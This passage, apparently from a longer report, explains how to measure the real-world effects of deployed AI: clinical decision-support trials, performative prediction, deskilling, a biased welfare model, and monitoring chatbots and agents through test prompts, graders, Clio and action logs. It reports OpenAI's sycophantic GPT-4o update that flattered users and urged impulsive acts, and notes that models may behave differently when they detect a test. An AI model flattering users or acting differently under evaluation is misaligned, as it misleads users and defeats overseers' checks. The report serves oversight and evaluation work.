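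Penda then watched clinicians at work and found that alerts often arrived too slowly and that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. Penda sped up the software, coached clinicians and told them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

A high rate of unfollowed alerts can mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them, or read them and disagreed, and each problem needs a different remedy. Comparing clinicians by this rate rewards those who give in to wrong alerts.

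### Overrides and over-reliance

The same low override rate can come from careful staff or from staff who have stopped checking. Suppose two wards each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which experts later judge to be wrong.

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate | Share of wrong recommendations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 45 of 100 | 5 of 900 | 5% | 45% |
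| Ward B | 5 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 5% | 5% |

Ward B would do equally well by overriding recommendations at random. To tell the wards apart, the hospital needs experts to review a random sample of recommendations, including ones staff accepted. It could also put wrong recommendations into a training exercise and count how many of them staff catch. Doing this with real patients would be dangerous unless someone was ready to step in.

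Another method is to record what people decide before they see a recommendation. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) did this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient, saw feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Doctors at the clinic examined the same patients and judged both plans without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests provided an objective check. This design isolates the effect of the feedback on the decision, although having to write a first draft may make people think harder than they usually would.

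Staff may also agree with a tool to protect themselves. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Allan Tucker of Brunel University says that an expert who overrules an AI system may have to defend that choice if it turns out badly, so agreeing can seem safer. A hospital that asks nurses for a reason only when they override a flag adds to this pressure. It could also ask them to explain a few of the flags they accept.

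Staff can also rely on a tool too little. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial at Penda in which experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, partly followed it in 57% and did not follow it in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in 28% of cases. The override rate alone would not have shown whether the alerts or the clinicians were at fault.

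### How success corrupts the records

The tool looks less accurate as nurses prevent more deteriorations. If they prevent half of the 60 flagged deteriorations, measured precision falls from 30% to 15% and measured sensitivity from 60% to 43% (30 of 70). Under the hospital's plan, it decides whether to suspend the tool if sensitivity falls below 45% in any week, so it might suspend a tool that is helping nurses prevent deteriorations.

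Retraining on these records can do more harm. Among flagged patients, the warning signs now seem to indicate half the real risk. Suppose the tool flags anyone with a risk above 15%. The retrained model would estimate a 10% risk for a patient whose real risk is 20%, and so would not flag them. No nurse would come early, and the risk would return to 20%. The next set of records would reflect this, so retraining on them would restore the flag, but only after some patients had gone without help.

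Leaving treated patients out of the training data does not solve the problem, because it removes most of the patients with warning signs. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as a causal intervention, in which the prediction is one of the causes of the outcome. In the hospital, patients with the same readings all get the same score. If those patients do well, ordinary records cannot show whether the readings were harmless or the flag brought a nurse in time. To find out, the hospital would need to compare them with patients who had the same readings but whose flags nobody saw.

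### Predictions that change what they predict

Researchers call a prediction "performative" when making it changes the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a navigation app whose fastest route becomes congested because many drivers take it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the idea to economists in the 1950s and credits Perdomo and colleagues with founding the modern field in 2020.

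In ordinary machine learning, developers look for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed distribution of cases. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model. If *D*(*θ*) is the distribution that results from using model *θ*, the quantity to minimise is

*R*(*θ*) = average error of *θ* on cases drawn from *D*(*θ*).

A model is "performatively stable" if, on the cases that arise from using it, no other model would have a smaller error. Retraining a stable model on those cases does not change it.

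Suppose 200 patients have identical readings and a 30% risk without a flag. Nurses pay more attention to higher scores, so that

actual risk = 30% − 0.5 × score.

A score of 30% lowers the risk to 15%. A model retrained on that result gives a score of 15%, so nurses pay less attention and the risk rises to 22.5%. Further rounds of retraining bring the risk to 18.75%, then 20.6%, and eventually close to 20%. At a score of 20%, patients deteriorate 20% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated and retraining no longer changes it. But 40 of the 200 patients now deteriorate, compared with 30 when the score was 30%, twice the actual rate.

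*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that organisations should respond to performativity with continuous institutional engagement instead of looking for an equilibrium. The hospital example supports the objection to equilibrium, since the stable model is worse for patients. But "engagement" is too vague to guide anyone, and the hospital would still need to measure the effects of its scores.

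An accurate model can cause the harm it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The centre uses a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours because they are predicted to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. These invented numbers show what could happen to 100 patients of each kind.

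| Policy | Alive at six months, slow-growing | Alive at six months, fast-growing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 50 | 0.55 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 30 | 0.65 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUROC improves, because withholding treatment widened the gap that the model predicts.

The researchers prove that such models exist in a simple setting, where patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. High accuracy on old records therefore does not rule out harm. In simulations, the harm arose without extreme treatment effects and sometimes raised AUROC by more than 0.1. These results show that the harm can occur, but not how often it does in practice.

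In this setting, interpreting a change in AUROC requires knowing what doctors did before the model was introduced. If staff start treating high-risk patients who previously went untreated, a fall in AUROC means benefit and a rise means harm. If everyone previously got the treatment and now only high-risk patients do, the opposite is true. The hospital is closer to the first situation, but its nurses already caught some deteriorating patients, so it can't infer benefit from a falling AUROC.

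If a model is well calibrated both on the old records and after staff start acting on it, the risk in each group has not changed, so in this setting using the model made no difference to outcomes. An operator who wants the model to improve outcomes can therefore expect its calibration to change after launch.

### Four ways to measure the effect

The four usual designs differ in where they find the comparison group.

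| Design | What the hospital compares | Main statistical weakness | Main ethical concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout group | Flagged patients whose flags staff see, and flagged patients chosen at random whose flags stay hidden | Staff habits may affect both groups | Hiding a warning that might help |
| Staggered rollout | Wards that have the tool and wards still waiting for it | Few wards, and they differ | Some wards wait longer |
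| Cut-off comparison | Patients scoring just above and just below the cut-off | Few patients, all with similar scores | None beyond normal use |
| Before-and-after series | Weeks before and after launch | Anything else that changed | A wrong answer may keep a harmful tool in use |

**Holdout groups** give the clearest answer for a single flag. To have 80% power to detect a fall in deterioration from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, each group needs about

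*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients. For a fall from 30% to 25%, that is about 1,250. The hospital flags 200 patients a week, so hiding half the flags would give it an answer in 12 to 13 weeks. It could detect a fall to 15% in little more than a week, but a fall to 28% would take about a year and a half.

If the tool lowers deterioration by five percentage points, hiding 1,250 flags leads to about 62 deteriorations that staff could have prevented. Hiding only one flag in ten would reduce that to about 36, but the study would take 36 weeks. If the tool is useless, nurses would have answered its false alarms for about five extra months.

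A holdout group is easiest to defend when doctors do not know whether the flags help. An ethics committee should approve it, and someone independent should be able to stop it early. The hospital could also show every flag above a very high score, even in the holdout group. In Penda's first study, for example, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician without access to AI Consult. The tool had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. Nobody can know whether the alerts would have saved this patient. Sending the most serious hidden alerts to a senior doctor would reduce the danger, though it would also make the tool's measured effect smaller.

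**Staggered rollout** avoids hiding flags from nurses who have the tool. The hospital draws lots for the order in which wards receive it, which is fair if it cannot train every ward at once. If wards' usual deterioration rates vary with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, the difference in average rates between two groups of five wards will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, however many patients the study includes. Reliably detecting a five-point effect requires that second standard deviation to be 1.8 points or less. The analyst should therefore also compare each ward with its own earlier results, and use the waiting wards to account for seasonal changes. The effect may also grow as staff gain experience with the tool. At Penda, treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and 13% lower over the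 next seven weeks.

**A cut-off comparison** compares patients just below and just above the score at which the hospital flags them. If the cut-off is 15%, patients who score 14% and 16% have nearly the same risk, but nurses see a flag only for those at 16%. A sudden drop in deterioration at the cut-off would be evidence that flags help. With 20 patients a week just below the cut-off and 20 just above, detecting a drop in deterioration from 15% to 10% would take about 34 weeks, or longer once the analyst adjusts for risk rising with the score. The result provides little information about the sickest patients. The method also fails if nurses can see the scores, or if another rule applies at the same cut-off.

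**A before-and-after series** is the easiest to arrange. The hospital's eight-week silent trial would include about 1,600 flagged patients, enough to compare with the first eight weeks of live use. But if the silent trial took place during an influenza outbreak, deterioration might have fallen afterward even without the tool. Data from many earlier weeks helps the analyst estimate seasonal patterns. Results from maternity, where the hospital does not use the tool, could reveal changes that affected the whole hospital.

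### Penda Health's AI adviser

Penda has used randomly chosen comparison groups to measure several of the steps between recommendations and their effects on people. For the study that Korom and colleagues describe, it randomly gave half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The study covered nearly 40,000 patient visits with 106 clinicians between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits. In the main seven-week period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reduction in treatment errors was about one for every 14 visits. Their median visit was also longer, at 16 minutes instead of 13.

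Some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The doctors on the panel saw only the notes, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end, notes were typically 600 characters long in the group with the tool and 490 in the other group. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only moderately more often than chance would predict. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda called patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better. Chance could explain that difference, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

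Agweyu and colleagues designed their follow-up trial to measure patient outcomes. They randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment mattered because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group and only 9% of the control group.

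The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but it was too small to detect a modest one. Even if patients' outcomes were independent of one another, detecting a fall in failures from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients in each group, more than twice as many as the trial had. Reviewers who assessed 2,000 visits found that the odds that a clinician had recorded an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. The share of feverish patients who received antibiotics was nearly the same in both groups, but spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost 4 cents.

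*AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) is an announcement by NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre whose staff took part in the trial. Its headline is fair, because there is reasonably good evidence that AI Consult improves recorded decisions. But decisions are an intermediate step, and it is still unknown whether more patients recover because of the tool.

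### Colonoscopists without their AI

Using a tool can also change how well people work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after.

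| Period | AI | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Not yet introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The last row of the table shows how a holdout group can mislead. In the later period, detection with the AI on was about three points higher than with it off, but about three points lower than before the centres had any AI, although chance could explain the second gap. If doctors had become less attentive when the AI was off, a holdout group would make the tool look beneficial when it was only offsetting a decline it had caused. The same could happen at the hospital if nurses learned to wait for flags and neglected patients whose flags were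 hidden. A silent trial before launch records how staff work before they can come to depend on the tool.

The study has serious weaknesses, many of which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start saw the largest declines, which can happen by chance because unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average.

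van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, offer another explanation. Doctors may practise less of what the tool does well and pay more attention to other parts of the examination. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. The advice is sensible whether or not their explanation is right, and the Polish study did not measure whether other parts of the examination improved. In their published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the work as "hypothesis-generating".

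A newer trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. It counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
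|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was gone were 0.93 times the odds before, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls below that range, so a decline that large is unlikely in the Norwegian group, but a smaller one is possible. The trials also measured slightly different things, since the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were switching between days with it and days without.

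*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, calls the results of a different colonoscopy study reassuring. These findings do not establish that AI makes doctors worse. But a hospital that never measures how its doctors perform without AI would not notice a decline in their skills until the system failed.

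### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

In welfare administration, a flag can itself harm an applicant, because it leads to an investigation instead of help. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to identify which applications for social assistance needed a closer look. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model used 15 pieces of information and was trained on past applications and whether each had required further investigation. From April to July 2023, the city tried it on live applications, with an employee checking each result. The city said it would decide afterwards whether the new method was better for its residents.

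The city had found bias in earlier tests and revised the model. Some biases, including one against women, remained in the live pilot, and the city abandoned the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city found Smart Check "still not fair and effective". Both organizations describe a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, which obtained several versions of the model and data on its assessments of real applicants.

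A correction that works on old records can fail on new applicants, whose circumstances differ. Small pilots can also miss a bias. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of honest women and 15% of honest men. To detect this difference reliably, a city would need about 900 honest applicants of each sex. It would also have to establish who was honest, which means investigating some people the model did not flag and the city has no reason to suspect. The harm to them is the burden of being investigated, rather than the loss of possible help as in the hospital's holdout group. A city should therefore keep such checks light and tell applicants that some checks are random.

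Having an employee check each result is only a partial safeguard. The employee can clear an honest applicant, but women would still face more checks than men if the model flagged them more often.

Although Amsterdam's pilot failed as a product, it was a useful assessment because the city looked for harm before committing itself and acted on what it found. Measuring bias can easily make a city look worse than one that does not measure it. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

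### Harms nobody planned to measure

Causal designs measure outcomes that someone has chosen in advance, and other harms come to light only when people describe them. Between May 2022 and April 2024, Amnesty International studied the fraud-control algorithms in Denmark's welfare system. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, people Amnesty interviewed described the fear and distress of being under investigation. An agency's statistics might record the same investigation as a case closed with no fraud found. Interviews can show what a harm is like and how it comes about, but not how common it is, since the people who agree to talk are not a random sample.

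Complaints and incident reports have the same limitation. Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the first study, five about the group without AI Consult and seven about the group with it. These numbers are far too small to compare, but a review of each case showed that in three of the seven, the tool had raised an alert that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen it or acted on it. In another three, the tool had failed to suggest a safer alternative.

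The share of appeals that succeed does not show what share of all decisions were wrong. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people, 20 appeal and 10 win. Half of the appeals succeed, but the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 1%, if all the people who did not appeal were rightly refused, to 99%, if none of them were. Reviewing a random sample of the other 980 cases would narrow the range. The agency should also find out why so few people appealed, since the form may be difficult or the notice may not mention a right of appeal.

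*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting reports from people affected by a system and analysing them together to find patterns that no single report reveals. The main difficulty is that some people are more likely to report than others.

| | People | Harmed | Share of those harmed who report it | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,000 | 50 | 20% | 10 |
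| Group B | 1,000 | 100 | 5% | 5 |

Suppose Group B suffers twice as much harm as Group A but files half as many reports. An analyst who takes the reports at face value, or assumes that the two groups report harm at similar rates, will wrongly conclude that Group B suffers less. Correcting this mistake requires other evidence. Verifying some of the reports would not be enough, because the operator would still be missing information about people who were harmed but did not report it. The operator would have to contact a random sample from each group. Changes in one group's reports over time are easier to interpret. If Group B's reports rise from five a month to 15 just after a software update, it is reasonable to suspect the update, unless the operator also made reporting easier.

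All these channels miss people who do not know that a system was involved and people who never applied for a benefit because they feared an investigation. They also miss harms too small to report. Suppose nurses responding to flags keep each of the week's 1,800 unflagged patients waiting three minutes longer for pain relief. Together, those patients would wait an extra 90 hours in pain, and probably none of them would complain. A staggered rollout could detect the delay, but only if the hospital recorded waiting times for unflagged patients.

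## Monitoring chatbots, agents and other general-purpose systems

The hospital's tool gives each patient a score, which staff can later compare with what happened to the patient. Suppose the hospital also offers a chatbot that is built on another company's general-purpose model and answers patients' questions after they go home. The hospital still needs to know whether the chatbot has changed, whether its advice is right and how that advice affects patients, but all three are harder to find out than they are for the scoring tool.

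A patient who asks about a swollen ankle could get several good answers, and an accurate answer can still leave out essential advice. The hospital therefore has to write down what counts as a failure, such as not telling someone with signs of a blood clot to seek urgent care. Patients will also ask about things nobody planned for, such as debts or a divorce. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier.

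A chatbot's answers to the same question also vary. Patients may tell it things they would not want hospital staff to read. The provider can change the model without any action by the hospital. For example, OpenAI made five major updates in about a year to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

### Rerunning a fixed set of prompts

The simplest check is to ask the live system the same set of questions every day and after every known change, and to check each answer against written criteria for that question. The questions should reach the model the same way patients' questions do, because a test on a separate copy of the model can miss faults in the servers or the hospital's software.

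The hospital should ask each question several times. Suppose the set includes 20 descriptions of emergencies, and the chatbot fails to recognise an emergency one time in 100. Asking each question once would reveal a failure on only 18% of days, while asking each ten times would reveal at least one on 87% of days. The hospital should also report results for the emergencies separately, since a few failures would barely change an average over hundreds of easy questions.

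A fixed set of test prompts covers only the problems that someone thought of. A provider could also tune its model to a published set, so the hospital should keep its questions private and replace some of them regularly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes, from the safety organisation's earlier work with OpenAI, that models may behave differently when they detect a test. The hospital therefore still needs to look at real conversations, even when test results are good.

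### The faults that degraded Claude

In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, complained that its answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company found these complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent, and found three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run the models.

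| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Fix deployed on 4 September and complete on its own platforms by 16 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Servers sometimes favoured words that did not belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer | Rolled back on 2 September |
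| Word selection | 25–26 August | New code exposed a hidden fault that could remove the likeliest next word from consideration | Rolled back for different models from 4 September |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, a programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. After one request reached a wrong server, the user's next request was likely to go there too, so some users were affected much more than others.

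In December 2024 engineers had added a workaround for a problem related to the word-selection fault. In August they removed it, believing that they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. That fault came and went depending on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations affected by the faults. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

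Ordinary testing would have had difficulty detecting the fault. Suppose Claude normally passes 90% of test questions, and misrouted requests pass only half as often. If testers asked 500 questions while 0.8% of requests were misrouted, about four would reach the wrong servers, and the pass rate would fall by less than half a percentage point. Chance alone moves the pass rate by more than one point in a test of that size. Reliably detecting the fault would take about 55,000 answers. In the worst hour, the pass rate would have fallen by seven points, and 500 questions would have been enough.

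Testing each group of servers separately would take far fewer questions. A few dozen per group would be enough to distinguish a pass rate of 90% from one of 45%. Only the provider can do this, because customers do not choose which server answers them. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

Customers would have had little information to diagnose the problem, because the model's name stayed the same throughout and its quality depended on where they bought it. Misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the routing fault began, Anthropic announced in its public notice of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. A hospital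 that kept a dated record of its own test results and patients' complaints could at least have told Anthropic when the problem started.

### Sampling and grading conversations

Suppose patients have 10,000 conversations a month with the hospital's chatbot, and a nurse can read 300 of them. If 1.3% of conversations contain harmful advice, a random sample of 300 will include about four harmful conversations. An automated grader can help the nurse find many more. The grader is usually a language model that reads every conversation and flags some of them, following written instructions on what to look for.

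Graders make mistakes, so the share they flag is not the share that is harmful. Let *s* be the grader's sensitivity, *c* its specificity (the share of harmless conversations it correctly leaves unflagged) and *p* the true share of harmful conversations. The share it flags is

*f* = *sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*),

which gives

*p* = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

If sensitivity is 80%, specificity is 98% and the grader flags 3% of conversations, then *p* = 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3%. A month's results would look like this.

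| | Harmful advice | No harmful advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 103 | 197 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 9,675 | 9,700 |
| Total | 128 | 9,872 | 10,000 |

Because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones, only about a third of the conversations the grader flags are harmful, even though it correctly classifies about 98% of the harmless ones.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of specificity. Suppose the hospital estimated it by having people check the grader on 1,000 harmless conversations. The margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points either way, so the estimated share of harmful conversations could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.4%. Narrowing the margin to 0.2 points would take about 19,000 harmless conversations.

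Reading the flagged conversations is a better use of the nurse's time. If the nurse finds harmful advice in 103 of the 300, precision is 34%, with a margin of error of about five points. Multiplying precision by the flagged share and dividing by sensitivity again gives an estimate of 1.3%, but the range narrows to 1.1% to 1.5%. This still treats the 80% sensitivity as exact, and sensitivity is hard to measure because only about one unflagged conversation in 400 is harmful. The nurse can read more of the conversations that the grader nearly flagged, as with the patients who scored just below the cut-off. Staff can also write harmful examples and see how many the grader catches, though invented examples may be easier to spot than real ones.

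Changes in the flagged share can also mislead. If the true share of harmful conversations doubled, the flagged share would rise only from 3% to 4%. It would rise by the same amount if the chatbot stayed the same but the grader's specificity fell from 98% to 97%, as it might after an update to the model behind the grader. The hospital should therefore rerun the grader on a stored set of conversations each month, since different marks on the same conversations would show that the grader has changed.

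Graders may also share the weaknesses of the systems they grade. A grader that scores agreeable answers highly will not flag a chatbot that gives too many of them, so people need to keep checking a sample of the graded answers.

### User ratings and OpenAI's sycophantic update

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are easy to collect and come from the people the system is meant to serve. But most of them measure whether the user liked the answer, which can be very different from whether it was good, as OpenAI learned in April 2025.

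OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, so the model learned to give answers that people rated highly. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

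The checks before release gave this picture:

- Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, whose work was not yet part of the release process.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's, people seemed to like it.
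- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI had to choose between encouraging numbers and a few testers' unease, and it released the update. It later called this "the wrong call".

The numbers deserved less weight than they got, because OpenAI had based both the model's training and its testing partly on thumbs ratings. A model trained to raise a measure will probably raise it whether or not the model becomes more useful, so the good result added little to what the company already knew. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they were independent of the ratings used in training.

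OpenAI monitored early use of the update and feedback on it over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

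OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected few people to notice. The company explains why its checks failed but does not report how many users received harmful advice in those few days or what they did with it.

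### Summarising use without reading the conversations

Providers use test prompts and graders to look for problems that someone has already identified. To find unexpected ones, a provider has to see how people use its system, but having staff read millions of private conversations would be impractical and intrusive.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to monitor chatbot conversations. A language model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for. The software converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and uses these to sort the summaries into groups. A model then gives each group a title and description, and arranges the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

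To protect privacy, the model leaves personal details out of the summaries and descriptions, the software drops groups that involve too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final groups when they audited an analysis of 5,000 conversations, but they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee privacy mathematically. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from summaries like these. Operators should therefore treat the summaries as sensitive, though less so than the conversations.

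To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. It may do worse on real conversations, which are messier. Running it on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

Anthropic has used Clio to find abuse that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless on its own, but staff found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Anthropic also used Clio after October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, because it knew its testers could not foresee every risk.

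In another use, the researchers compared Anthropic's safety filters with a separate model's rating of how worrying each conversation was. The two broadly agreed, and their disagreements pointed to likely errors in the filters. The filters often flagged people asking for help with a CV, perhaps because CVs contain so many personal details, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed sexually explicit text when a user asked to have it translated. The researchers treated the model's rating as correct, so they would not have detected mistakes that the filters and the model shared.

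Privacy protections are weaker when Anthropic investigates abuse. It keeps small groups, skips the final privacy check and can trace results to individual accounts, although only a few authorised staff may see those results. This is hard to avoid, because banning an account requires identifying it. A hospital using such a tool should tell patients about both kinds of use.

Clio helps little with rare events because it looks for patterns across many conversations. A single conversation in which a patient received dangerous advice would go unnoticed in a group labelled something like "questions about medication". Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent, and that its results need further checking before anyone acts on them.

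### Recording what agents do

An agent is a system that takes actions as well as producing text. If the hospital lets its chatbot move and cancel appointments, monitoring becomes easier in one respect, because an action leaves a trace outside the conversation. When the agent tells a patient that it has moved an appointment to Tuesday at ten, the hospital can check the appointment calendar.

For each task, the hospital should record:

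- what the patient asked for
- every action the agent tried, with the exact details it entered and the response from the other software
- any action that the software refused
- who approved the action, if it needed approval
- the state of the calendar before and after
- the versions of the model and its instructions

Blocked actions are worth logging because they are near misses. If the agent tries 50 times in a week to open other patients' records, the access controls have worked, but someone should find out why it is trying. The agent should not have permission to change the log.

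Ordinary software can check many actions against clear rules without a grader. For example, it can block an agent from cancelling an appointment unless the patient has confirmed the cancellation. Graders are still useful for judgements that rules cannot capture, such as whether the agent understood which appointment the patient meant.

Long tasks need checks along the way because small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete only about 82% of 20-step tasks without a mistake, assuming the steps are independent. Checking only the end result would catch most serious errors but might miss that the agent read records it did not need.

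A log with no failures is stronger evidence of reliability when it covers more tasks. As a rule of thumb, after *n* tasks with no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. If the agent has completed 3,000 tasks without a wrongful cancellation, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. A hospital that could not accept that rate would need more evidence, or a person to approve each cancellation.

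Some models also write out their reasoning before they act, which can help explain a strange action. It is less clear how far an operator can rely on this text to reveal a model's bad intentions. Apollo Research is investigating at OpenAI whether such reasoning would be detectable.

### Measuring disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which comes mainly from Anthropic, is the largest published attempt to find harm to users in ordinary conversations. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. The paper calls this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a person values.

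One model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The researchers then used Clio's method to describe common patterns.

| What the grader found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
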